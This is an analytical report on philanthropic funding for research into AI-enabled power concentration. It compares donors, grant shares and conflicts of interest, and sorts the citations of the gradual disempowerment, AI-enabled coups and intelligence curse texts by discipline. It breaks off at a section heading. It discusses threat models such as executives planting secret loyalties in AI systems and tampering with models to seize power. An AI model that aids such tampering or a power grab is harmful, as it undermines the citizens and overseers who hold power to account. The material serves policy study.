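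One of these centers was the Shaping the Future of Work program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. They planned to study why jobs had become worse for workers without college degrees, with possible causes including technology, trade and management practices. Another, at Johns Hopkins University, planned to draw on political science, history, sociology and economics. Its scholars included Henry Farrell, who later co-wrote the argument that even a heavily automated government would depend on people.

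European funders were organizing at about the same time. Seven foundations, including Luminate, Mozilla and Stiftung Mercator, backed a European AI Fund to help civil society groups monitor the effects of AI and hold its users to account (European AI Fund, 2020). It started in September 2020 with a €1 million open call (Philea, *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe*, 2020). The fund, which later became the European AI & Society Fund, has by its own count awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organizations in 27 countries.

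The European AI & Society Fund is blunter about companies than the AI safety donors are. Its *About Us* page opens by claiming that a handful of large companies now steer AI for their own benefit. The fund's money helped the Spanish group Civio go to the Supreme Court over BOSCO, software the government uses to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio won, setting a precedent for the public's right to know how such software works. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose the ability to contest automated decisions, and Civio's case is a small example of people defending that ability.

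The largest commitment came later. Ten American foundations announced Humanity AI on October 14, 2025, with Omidyar Network and MacArthur as co-chairs, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The members, which also include Ford, Mozilla, Mellon and Packard, pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said in the foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

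Members make much of this money available through their own programs and put some into a shared fund. The first shared grants totaled $8 million and date to May 12, 2026, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ten organizations received $500,000 each, including DAIR; the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labor and government; and TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable. The other $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will start by holding discussions in public libraries about how communities could direct the use of AI, according to the Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title.

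The members also promised a $10 million open call for that summer. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* explains that the call would favor organizations led by and accountable to affected communities. Longview, by contrast, judges applicants on their past achievements, strategic judgment and how their work would reduce the risk of extreme concentration of power.

The earlier grants show that AI safety donors were late, at least to research on corporate power and work. Humanity AI itself is not evidence of this, because its members announced it more than a year after the Future of Life Institute's call. None of the earlier grants was for studying secret loyalties or robot armies, and Hewlett's were about the economy as a whole, with AI a small part at most. The AI safety donors joined an existing field on some subjects and helped start a new one on others.

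The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar argues that Hewlett identifies threats to American democracy but in practice moderates radical change and protects the corporate order behind those threats. In *Inderjeet Parmar on the Hewlett Foundation* (2026), he calls the resistance of liberal philanthropy "performative and bounded". His criticism is of one foundation, but it is a reason not to assume that older funders challenged corporate power just because they named it first.

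### Money, methods and companies' present power

"Turn" is too strong a word for what AI safety donors have done if they spend only a small fraction of their AI budgets on questions of power. The Future of Life Institute offered at most $4 million, less than 1% of what Humanity AI's members pledged a year later. That comparison overstates the older foundations' spending on power, since their pledge also covers education and the arts. Humanity AI's first $8 million in shared grants is closer in scale, though the two sets of grants fund very different work, such as a library discussion program and a study of how dictators could use AI.

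The choice of disciplines matters because a donor can ask a question from political economy and fund researchers in other fields to answer it. Longview named political science and economics among the fields it hoped to attract, but short grants suit people who build models, draft laws or test software better than those who do fieldwork or archival research, which take longer. Hewlett instead paid universities to hire staff and develop courses. The Schöpflin Foundation in Germany, which funds work against undue corporate influence in politics, supports organizations for three to ten years, according to the European AI Fund. The idea of a turn would be more convincing if political scientists and sociologists did much of the work that AI safety donors have funded, but if the same safety researchers did most of it, the donors have probably extended their old program.

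The funders disagree most about the power companies already have. The European AI & Society Fund treats it as the main problem. The Future of Life Institute treats it as the start of a problem, and expects AI to concentrate power "further". The Survival and Flourishing Fund also warned in its 2026 announcement of "a further concentration of wealth and power". Longview regards the leading AI companies as central, but mainly because of what someone could soon do with their systems. It wanted to fund policies on what those companies should refuse to provide to governments, and audits for tampering with their models. A study of how the same companies lobby over taxes would have been harder to justify on those grounds.

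These positions differ sharply on data centers. Longview made "Building compute in democracies" one of its twelve areas because it thinks power is less likely to become dangerously concentrated if several allied democracies have the computers that advanced AI needs. It favors ambitious construction in those countries and wants them to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. In *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the European AI & Society Fund credits its grantees with having "put a brake on mushrooming data centres" that use up resources and raise electricity bills.

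The European AI & Society Fund has since become less hostile to data center construction. Its *Call for proposals*, which offered €2 million in 2026 for campaigns on data centers, jobs and young people, asks for ways to help communities shape construction as well as resist it. Still, the fund and Longview could view a large American-owned data center outside Dublin differently. Longview could see it as a way to move some computing power from the United States to another democracy, while the European fund could see it as giving more power to one of the world's most powerful companies and leaving neighbors with higher bills.

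Both views could be right, since they concern different dangers on different timetables. Longview expects decisive steps could come within five years, so it would rather fund defenses against a takeover than slower work on companies' everyday influence. Someone who thinks a takeover would grow out of that everyday influence would fund the slower work first.

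## Who paid for the work and how much

Open Philanthropy paid for most of *AI-Enabled Coups* through salaries, since Davidson and Finnveden were on its staff when they did most of the research. Grant totals leave out this money, but this is still the clearest case of an AI safety donor paying for one of the three main texts.

The six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* had several employers, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a taxpayer-funded British government body. Another was Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2 million over two years, but described the grant only as support for AI safety research. It is unclear who funded a third employer, Telic Research.

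Funding is easier to trace for Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS). Tallinn awarded it $64,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, shortly before the paper appeared. The award rose to $706,000 in 2025 and to $1.58 million in 2026, when Moskovitz contributed as well. Part of each later award is a matching pledge, which ACS receives only if other donors give.

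The fund's support for ACS grew mostly after the paper came out. The paper probably helped, but the fund was also growing fast, from about $35 million in 2025 to $63.6 million in its main round of 2026. The awards were for general support, so they don't show how much ACS spent on gradual disempowerment rather than its other research.

Two people who wrote about gradual disempowerment have also judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Deger Turan, one of the paper's six authors, was an assessor in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote the similar scenario that Jedlička examined, was an assessor on the Fairness track in 2025. That track recommended nothing for ACS that year, so there is no sign of favoritism. But the people who write about this subject and those who choose what to fund come from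 the same small group.

Forethought, which published the coups report in April 2025, received $103,000 from the fund that year. That amount would not pay several researchers for long, so other donors must cover most of its costs. The fund's 2026 list includes no award to Forethought, which may not have applied.

It is unclear who, if anyone, paid for *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago had worked at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and later co-founded Workshop Labs, but neither job is evidence that a donor paid for the essays.

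### The Future of Life Institute's awards

The Future of Life Institute chose 13 projects from its call on power concentration. It describes nine of them, which fall into four kinds:

| Kind of work | Projects |
|---|---|
| Journalism | Articles on how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military; investigations of who controls AI development |
| Law | Guidance on national security in antitrust cases about AI; a review of laws on mass surveillance |
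| Political measurement | An index of how AI helps concentrate power under different kinds of government; forecasts of how likely power structures are to become permanent |
| Technical work | A system for paying the owners of data; simulations of manipulation on social media; safeguards that people cannot strip out of open models |

The largest award, $1,661,750, went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, for technical work, according to Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*. That is nearly five times the $350,000 that Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) lists for the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup. The institute had expected to give most projects between $100,000 and $500,000, and no more than $4 million in all. An unofficial tally puts the 13 awards at about $5.6 million, which would make OpenMined's share 30%.

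OpenMined's project is closer to political economy than its technical label suggests. AI companies train their models on text from newspapers, research institutes and websites, some of which have sued or blocked access. OpenMined will build a prototype that lets a newspaper keep its archive on its own computers. An AI system would send queries to those computers, which would process them, and the newspaper would be paid. The newspaper could refuse terms it dislikes, which would give it leverage over AI companies. The project would do little for people who have no archive to withhold, such as readers or truck drivers.

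For the antitrust project, the Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI will write a framework for deciding when national security should count in antitrust decisions. Governments may soon have to weigh the two, and American agencies have little guidance on how to do it. For example, the Federal Trade Commission might want to break up a dominant AI company while the Pentagon objects that this would help China. Without a framework, a company could use its military importance to escape rules that apply to everyone else.

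The index will cover mature democracies as well as dictatorships. A measure designed for dictatorships might miss an elected government that slowly gains new means of control. The surveillance review will use interviews and research on terrorism and emergency powers to identify when a government is most likely to abuse AI. Both projects are well within political science, and neither requires a view on whether AI systems will try to take over.

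The institute has since funded related work outside the call. In July 2026 it gave $487,000 for reporting on AI, including relations between large technology companies and governments, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026). It has also supported a project to mobilize trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI, according to the grants directory Granted AI. The union project is the most direct attempt to use workers' leverage before AI can replace them.

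### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its two special tracks partly because of American party politics. It thinks some values that could benefit everyone get labeled left-wing or right-wing, and that a panel seeking consensus would then neglect them. So it assigns applications that promote a value to judges who strongly hold that value. The fund considers a society fair when accidents such as birthplace do not needlessly decide people's chances in life.

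In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had six assessors for its main track and three for each special track. It expected the assessors in each special track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million. According to the fund's results, the Freedom assessors recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness assessors $1.8 million.

Much of the Freedom figure was for work on subjects other than power. The track's biggest recommendation, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. ACS came fourth with $689,000, nearly all of its award that year. Forethought got only $6,000 from the Freedom track and $66,000 from the main one, although its work on coups clearly concerns a threat to freedom.

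Applicants could also mark their own proposals as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. Proposals marked for freedom received $11.82 million from all the assessors. The Freedom assessors alone recommended more than that, so they must have directed at least $2.2 million to proposals not marked for freedom. The fund acknowledges that its assessors crossed between tracks so much that the totals for each track are less meaningful than they seem.

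The Fairness money went to subjects closer to those the older foundations funded. The Fairness assessors recommended $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 for a Cornell University lab on responsible AI. The total was small and less than the fund had planned.

In 2026 Tallinn awarded $354,000, including a small matching pledge, to the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 to the Civic Machines Lab at the Technical University of Munich. The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's economic gains, got $16,000. A conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, got $30,000 in the same round.

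### How large a share this is

The estimated share of AI safety money spent on questions of power depends on which grants are counted. A narrow count includes only ACS and Forethought, the two research groups that wrote main texts and have awards from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A wide count adds the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Plurality Institute and the Effective Institutions Project, which work on democracy and on how institutions make decisions. Both counts include general support and matching pledges in full, although groups may have spent some of the support on other work and donors may not have paid the full pledges.

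Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in 2025 on a single call for technical AI safety research, and the Future of Life Institute's 13 awards came to about $5.6 million. Adding the fund's round brings the 2025 total to about $80 million. In this comparison, the wide count also includes all 13 awards.

| | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 2% | 4% |
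| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | 2% | 6% |
| All three sums, 2025 | 1% | 9% |

The share in 2025 was between 1% and 9%, or about $0.8 million to $7.1 million. Most of the high figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's call. Leaving out OpenMined alone would lower the high figure from 9% to 7%.

The true share was probably nearer the low end, because the $80 million leaves out Coefficient Giving's many other AI grants, most of them for technical safety and governance. The calculation also leaves out the salaries that paid for the coups report, which would raise the share. The wide count for 2026 rose mainly because of one $2.2 million award to the Effective Institutions Project, most of it from Moskovitz. Any awards from Longview's 2026 call would raise that year's share further.

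Longview gets part of its money from the other donors. Besides the $15.2 million from Open Philanthropy, it received about $1.2 million from Tallinn in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding those gifts to the grants Longview makes could count the same money twice.

Tallinn also gave $400,000 in 2024 to support the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford, listed as "Economics of Transformative AI". That was more than six times the ACS award in the same year's main process. AI safety donors were therefore willing to fund economics research, at least by a well-known economist, before most of the recent writing on power appeared.

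Critics of AI safety donors give much larger totals. Technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put the total at more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

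Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 raised the total to nearly $3 billion, which covers many years and includes both money that donors have already spent and money they may spend later. One year's grants of $7.1 million are about 0.2% of that total, but it is a poor basis for a yearly share. The map is more useful for showing how few people supply the money, which is a fair concern in any field, including research on the concentration of power.

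### New money from AI companies

AI companies and their staff may soon have far more to give than current donors. EA Funds is preparing for this. It pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good. In 2026 it closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started a Transformative AI Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

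The new fund mainly supports work on technical safety and AI governance, including "post-AGI governance", or how to run a society once AI can do most of what people do. It lists this under reducing catastrophic risks and expects to make only a few grants for other purposes, which fits the view that donors have added to their old program instead of replacing it. The fund began with about $1 million and will typically make grants below $150,000, so its starting money would pay for about seven grants near that size.

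EA Funds expects that money will soon be plentiful and organizations able to use it will be scarce. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Whether someone tries out an idea at all can depend on a first grant of $25,000, and large funders rarely make grants that small. If the estimate is roughly right, a historian of coups or a scholar of welfare states who starts a small project now could attract far larger grants in a few years.

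Anthropic may provide a lot of this money. On October 18, 2026, it pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with shares worth $50 billion. If the company then grew to $1.5 trillion and the board added the extra 2%, the fund would hold 7%, worth $105 billion.

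5% of Anthropic was worth $48 billion at its latest valuation, according to *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026). A thousandth of that would be $48 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that about half of its employees take part in a program that matches their donations.

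None of this money has yet been set aside for research on power. Anthropic has not decided who will receive it or how it will govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The company says the fund could address, for example, AI's effect on jobs, and that it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. That is about 28 times what AI safety donors gave to work on power in 2025, by the wide count. Economists who study jobs may therefore find money more easily than people who study what governments do once they no longer need workers.

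The fund might also pay particular groups of people directly. This could help workers who lose their jobs, but they would then depend on the company as much as Kulveit and colleagues fear people would depend on the state.

### Whether researchers can stay independent

Companies that fund this research may be unwilling to support work that aims to limit their own power. Suppose an economist asked the Anthropic fund to support a plan for heavy taxes on AI companies. If a government adopted the plan, Anthropic's shares would probably fall, and the fund would have less to give. Anthropic would also own the fund outright and could replace whoever approved the grant. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not commit it to paying for unwelcome research.

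According to Olson, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion. The foundation can therefore overrule the company, at least formally, but it would still lose a lot of money if governments made AI less profitable.

Pillai calls AI companies' donations "a form of reputation management" and thinks they give because they expect people to hate them for lost jobs and strained local resources. That may be part of the motive, but who can cut off the grant matters more to a researcher. Whether a company gives selfishly or sincerely, it could leave researchers alone or avoid funding its critics.

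Existing AI safety donors have similar conflicts. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, for $124 million, in 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Moskovitz invested in the same round. The Future of Life Institute has a rule against taking money from AI developers, but Tallinn is one of the institute's donors, so the rule does not keep out all wealth from AI companies.

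The newsletter's main example is SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. Tallinn is its largest funder, and an Anthropic researcher advises it, including on how it calculates the ratings. In medicine, an institute that evaluated a drug would have to disclose that it had such ties to the drug's maker, whatever it found. No regulator requires this disclosure in AI safety, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The article accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply favorable, but argues that the arrangement would be a problem even if every rating were fair.

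These donors have paid for work that could cost them a great deal of money. In 2026 Tallinn awarded about $1 million, and Moskovitz $480,000, to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. If the campaign succeeded, Anthropic's shares would be worth much less. Open Philanthropy paid for most of *AI-Enabled Coups*, which warns about the heads of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute says it has no editorial control over the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's reporting.

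The reply is convincing about catastrophes, which the donors fear regardless of what they own, but weaker on ordinary corporate power. A donor who believes AI could kill everyone has a reason to support a pause even at great personal sacrifice, but that belief gives no similar reason to support higher taxes on shareholders or stronger unions. The awards to journalists, antitrust lawyers and a union project show that AI safety donors fund some of this work, though the awards are small and come mostly from one institute.

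Researchers would be safer with several donors who did not all own shares in the same companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced its matching pledges partly to make grantees less dependent on a single source. In 2025 the pledges came to $9.7 million, or 28% of the funding it recommended. Groups such as ACS must find other donors to collect the money, but many of the people newly able to give will be Anthropic employees.

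## Which disciplines the work draws on

Donor-funded research on political power could make little use of political science or sociology. One way to check is to sort the main texts' citations by discipline. Kulveit and colleagues list 70 works, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list 117 in Forethought's report on coups. The table below leaves out Drago and Laine's essays because they give their sources in links and footnotes instead of a single list.

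### What the two papers cite

In this count, a journal article belongs to the field of its journal, a chapter to the field of its volume, and a book to its author's field. Reports, working papers and articles in general science journals are classified by subject. Political science includes public administration and international relations. Economics includes official economic statistics, and AI research includes AI policy and AI companies' technical documents.

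| Field | Kulveit and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 19 (27%) | 51 (44%) |
| Political science | 10 (14%) | 21 (18%) |
| Economics | 10 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Forum posts, blogs and personal essays | 8 (11%) | 10 (9%) |
| Sociology | 3 (4%) | 0 |
| Law | 2 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Other | 18 (26%) | 23 (20%) |
| Total | 70 | 117 |

AI research is the largest group of sources in both the gradual disempowerment paper and the coups report. There are at least as many works from political science as from economics, and almost none from sociology. The works classed as "other" include philosophy, media studies and research on how cultures evolve in the gradual disempowerment paper, and are mostly news and government documents in the coups report.

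Some works could go in more than one row. Charles Tilly was a sociologist, and his book on how European states formed is counted as sociology, but political scientists use it at least as much as sociologists do. Moving it to political science would leave two sociology references, one of which is by a political scientist, Allan Dafoe, and was published in a journal of science and technology studies, a field close to sociology. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's volume on rentier states counts as political science because of its subject, although Beblawi is an economist. A statistical study of what causes coups counts as economics because economists wrote it for the journal *Public Choice*.

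Only four works appear on both reference lists, and all four are about advanced AI. The two groups therefore share a background in AI but chose their political science sources separately. Both discuss countries that depend on oil revenue, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beblawi and Luciani, while Forethought cites a later review by the political scientist Michael Ross. Neither list includes a study devoted to trade unions, strikes or protest movements, although both papers argue that AI would weaken people's ability to strike or protest.

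### How the gradual disempowerment paper explains the state

Counting citations gives a passing mention the same weight as a work the argument depends on. Kulveit and colleagues cite eight works to explain why governments serve people today, and none is about AI.

Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and soldiers for war and had to bargain with the people who could provide them. Those people gained a say in government as a result. Kulveit and colleagues take from him the idea that governments become more responsive when they depend on their citizens.

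Margaret Levi, a political scientist, asked why people pay taxes when no government can check everyone. She argued that people are more willing to pay if they think the government keeps its promises and others are paying too. The paper uses her work to argue that even routine government relies on cooperation, which citizens could withdraw.

Michael Lipsky, also a political scientist, studied police officers, teachers and welfare workers, whom he called "street-level bureaucrats". They have too many cases and too little time, so they must decide how the rules apply to each person. A welfare worker might overlook a form that arrived two days late. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion keeps governments connected to human needs, and that AI could remove it. They use Beblawi and Luciani's work on oil states to show what happens when a government depends less on its people.

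Tilly and Levi describe governments staffed by people. On what AI would change, Kulveit and colleagues cite other works, mostly on AI policy, digital surveillance and the automation of office work. They infer the link between the two sets of works themselves. That is reasonable for a new question, but Tilly and Levi support only the claims about the past.

Some of the original findings also lose detail when they are borrowed from other disciplines. Lipsky found that overworked officials often ration their help and favor people they consider deserving. A claimant whom officials tend to distrust might do better with a machine that applied the same rule to everyone. The paper mentions that AI could be more consistent, but treats the loss of officials' discretion mainly as a danger.

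The paper also cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the claim that governments provide schools because they depend on their citizens. Its example of that dependence is the need for an educated workforce. Paglayan herself argued that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts, to teach children to accept the existing order. If she is right, a government that no longer needed skilled workers might keep its schools open and teach obedience in them. This would still be bad for citizens, but it is a different prediction from closing the schools.

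The paper by Kulveit and colleagues uses sociology less than its headings suggest. Its review of earlier work includes a section titled "Economics, History, and Sociology", which covers seven works. Three are by the economist Robin Hanson, one is by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, one comes from a conference on AI and ethics, and one from a journal of international relations. The seventh, an article by Dafoe, is the only one close to sociology. Elsewhere the paper cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens once, for the point that people shape institutions and institutions shape what happens to people. Kulveit and colleagues say that future work will probably need sociology, anthropology and cultural studies.

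### What the coups report borrows

The coups report draws more on political science. It cites Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's dataset of past coups, Erica De Bruin's book on how rulers prevent coups, and Peter Feaver's review of research on civil-military relations, the study of how a country can have an army strong enough to protect it without the army taking over. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Backsliding* is about elected leaders who weaken courts, legislatures and other checks one step at a time.

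Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thank 38 people by name. Most are from AI safety and AI governance, but the list also includes De Bruin, Kaufman and Taeko Hiroi, a political scientist who has studied what triggers coups. Their comments are private, so readers cannot tell how much they changed the draft. Still, asking specialists to read a draft is a stronger sign of engagement than citing their books.

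One finding the report borrows is that social upheaval makes both coups and democratic backsliding more likely. Forethought's argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause upheaval through job losses, rivalry between countries, new disasters and bitter disputes over questions such as whether AI systems should have rights.
2. Past upheaval has gone along with more coups and more backsliding.
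3. AI could therefore raise the risk of a coup even in a country that never buys a military robot.

The finding connects ordinary economic disruption to a seizure of power, so the coups report's case does not depend entirely on robot armies. But other research on coups suggests that AI could also lower the risk. In the *Public Choice* study on Forethought's list, Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt tested 66 possible causes of coups and found that slow economic growth was among the most reliable, along with earlier coups and other political violence. The coups report expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in revenue. Rapid growth might calm a country in which AI had also destroyed many jobs, unless most of the gains went to a few people. The historical data can't settle which effect would be larger, because no country has had both at once.

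Powell and Thyne's dataset is also limited, because it counts only attempts by the military or other elites within the state to remove the head of government. That definition covers generals and defense ministers but not the head of an AI company. We can therefore learn something from past coups about how often officers succeed, but very little about the company executives whom Davidson and his coauthors worry about most in connection with secret loyalties.

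### What supports the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's essays draw on scholarship, blog posts, company announcements and news. The chapter that defines the intelligence curse refers to about 14 academic works, not counting those that appear only inside quotations. About half are in economics, two are by political scientists and two are by sociologists. Sociology's share is larger here than in either of the other texts.

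The chapter relies most on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who asked why some oil-rich governments are generous to their people and others are not. Drago and Laine quote them at length twice, first on the disagreement among scholars and then on the expectation that rulers with oil money will usually provide little welfare. They also report Eibl and Hertog's explanation for the exceptions, which is that a credible threat of revolt can make an autocrat build a welfare state. The chapter therefore includes evidence against the simple version of the resource curse.

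Drago and Laine argue that this exception would not last, using the sociologist Michael Mann's concept of "infrastructural power", which is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions everywhere it rules. A medieval king could execute a courtier but had trouble finding out what a distant village earned, whereas a modern government can deduct tax from nearly every paycheck. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase this power so much that a government could spot a revolt before it became a threat.

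This use of sociology is substantial because the case against relying on revolt partly depends on it. But Mann later wrote that infrastructural power runs in both directions, because organized groups can influence the state through the same institutions it uses to reach people. Payroll taxes, for instance, depend on employers, who can lobby. Drago and Laine would need to explain why AI would strengthen only the government's side.

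The other sociologist, Miguel Centeno, studied war and taxation in 19th-century Latin America. He found that wars there often left governments with debts instead of the strong tax systems one might expect from Tilly's account of Europe. Drago and Laine cite him on why governments with other income do not tax their people. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite his article, though it also limits the theory they take from Tilly.

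The essays draw their political theory from economics, international relations and history. When Drago and Laine discuss the worry that an AI disaster would lead to centralized control, they cite the economist Robert Higgs, who argued that governments gain powers in a crisis and give back only some of them. They also cite Ole Wæver, a scholar of international relations, on how officials can justify extraordinary measures by calling something a security problem. They rely on the historians Walter Scheidel and Ian Morris for the long history of inequality and social values.

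### The researchers and the people donors invite

Most of the researchers studied or worked in AI or the sciences before they began researching politics. Kulveit trained as a physicist, and two of his five co-authors work on machine learning. None of the six lists an affiliation with a political science or sociology department. Davidson studied physics and philosophy. He was introduced on Filan's podcast in August 2025 as working on how quickly AI would improve and, "more recently", coups.

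The researchers also read one another's drafts. Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt commented on both the gradual disempowerment paper and the coups report. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, reviewed early essays in *The Intelligence Curse*. Sam Manning reviewed the economic and political economy parts of those essays and also commented on the coups report. This probably made the three texts more consistent with one another, but reviewers who share a text's assumptions about AI are less likely to question those assumptions.

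Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call could bring in people from other backgrounds. Besides project grants, it offered career funding to people who wanted to move into research on power concentration. Its ten applicant profiles included postdoctoral researchers in fields such as law, political science, computer science and economics, and faculty in those four fields "or a related field". Other profiles included former military officers, civil servants and investigative journalists.

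The call does not mention sociology, though a sociologist could apply under "a related field". Longview says it wants a diverse range of disciplines, and it probably did not mean to exclude anyone. But academics often decide whether a call is for them by looking for their own field. The Johns Hopkins center that the Hewlett Foundation helped fund, by contrast, had named sociology.

The omission matters because several of the proposed safeguards depend on how people behave in organizations. The coups report says that employees who see a chief executive tampering with an AI system might report it, and its list includes four works on whistleblowing. A sociologist would also ask whether the employees would recognize the tampering as wrong. Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and found that NASA engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage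 to the rocket seals as normal. Staff at an AI company could similarly get used to small exceptions for the chief executive, such as access without logging, until a dangerous request looked routine, and legal protection for whistleblowers would do little to prevent that.

### Whether political scientists and sociologists have responded

Researchers in these disciplines could easily have missed the three texts. Kulveit and colleagues presented their argument at a machine learning conference, and the other two texts came out online. Much of the early debate took place on LessWrong, where few political scientists write.

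Some of the responses described earlier come from outside AI safety. Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, argued that AI reorganizes relations among people instead of removing people from government. Their argument is directly relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state. Jedlička answered the gradual disempowerment paper more directly. His main complaint is that it leaves out organized resistance, which sociologists have studied for decades.

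It is less clear how many political scientists and sociologists have taken up the work in their own journals. Review and publication often take more than a year, so a lack of published responses through 2026 would be weak evidence that they had rejected or ignored it. Better signs of uptake would be scholars of coups starting to include automated forces in their explanations, or scholars of oil states testing the comparison between oil revenue and AI revenue.

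People from AI governance have also published in political science. *Anarchy as Architect*, which Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine both use, appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*. Two of its three authors, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, have led the Centre for the Governance of AI. The article had to satisfy reviewers in international relations, but some of the political science in these texts still comes from people who were already working on AI.

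### Generalists and specialists

Donors have good reasons to fund generalists. Longview, which wants results quickly, invited applications from "a talented generalist" as well as from academics. Robots have never carried out a coup, so nobody is an expert on the subject, and someone has to connect what scholars of past coups know about soldiers with what engineers know about AI systems. Kulveit complains that specialists each expect some other institution to solve the problem, which is another reason to value people who look at several institutions together.

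Specialists may also be slow to take rapid progress in AI seriously. A political scientist who assumed that AI would remain at its 2024 level would have been badly wrong by late 2026. Longview asks applicants to consider what happens if present trends continue through the rest of the decade, which is easier for people who have followed AI closely.

Older research can still help answer new questions, as De Bruin's work on coups shows. Some rulers protect themselves by setting up armed forces outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard. De Bruin found that these forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke officers to attempt a coup while they still can. Forethought's researchers want to divide control of autonomous weapons among several people. If officers saw new robot units as a threat to their own position, the risk of a coup could be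 especially high in the years when the army was introducing them. A generalist who knew only that divided forces prevent coups would miss the risk during this transition.

A scholar can read a draft in a week and point out that a finding is disputed or applies only under certain conditions. The coups report shows that a small group can get such advice and still publish quickly. A reader who knew Paglayan's work would have needed only a few minutes to correct the gradual disempowerment paper's sentence about schools.

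Original research takes longer, so the terms of a grant matter more. Longview expected career funding to last around three months, though it would consider six to twelve for strong applicants. Its money for sabbaticals and reduced teaching would help a professor who already has data. Three months would not be enough for a sociologist to gain access to an AI company and watch how its staff handle unusual orders.

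Longview also caps university overhead, which covers buildings, administration and similar expenses, at 10% of a project's direct costs. This leaves more money for research, but many American universities normally charge several times that rate, and some may be reluctant to accept the grant. An independent group of generalists has no university administration to satisfy, so it can apply more easily even when a university department knows more about the subject.

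## Whether citizens' power depends on their labor

The arguments about gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and the intelligence curse all depend on the claim that people have political power partly because rulers need them. Rulers may need people to pay taxes, do skilled work, serve in the army or simply not revolt. AI could end some of these needs long before others, so it matters which ones have led rulers to share power in the past. Being needed may not be enough to gain political power. English farm laborers fed the country for centuries, but most of them could not vote until 1884.

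### Taxes and bargaining

Tilly thought some European rulers could get the money they needed without bargaining for it. Russian rulers needed money as badly as Dutch ones did, but they had few rich cities to tax or borrow from. They gave landlords power over the peasants and took much of what they needed by force. Dutch merchants could move their money elsewhere, so Dutch governments had to negotiate.

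Levi found a similar difference between medieval England and France. English kings had less bargaining power over taxes, and they gave Parliament powers that French kings did not have to give up. Levi argued that these concessions eventually helped the English crown raise more money, because people paid more willingly when their representatives had agreed to the tax.

The people who gained a say in these bargains were mostly landowners and merchants, who had something they could withhold. This supports the idea that leverage leads to representation, but it is much weaker support for the idea that ordinary workers gain power whenever a state depends on their work.

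### Oil revenue and democracy

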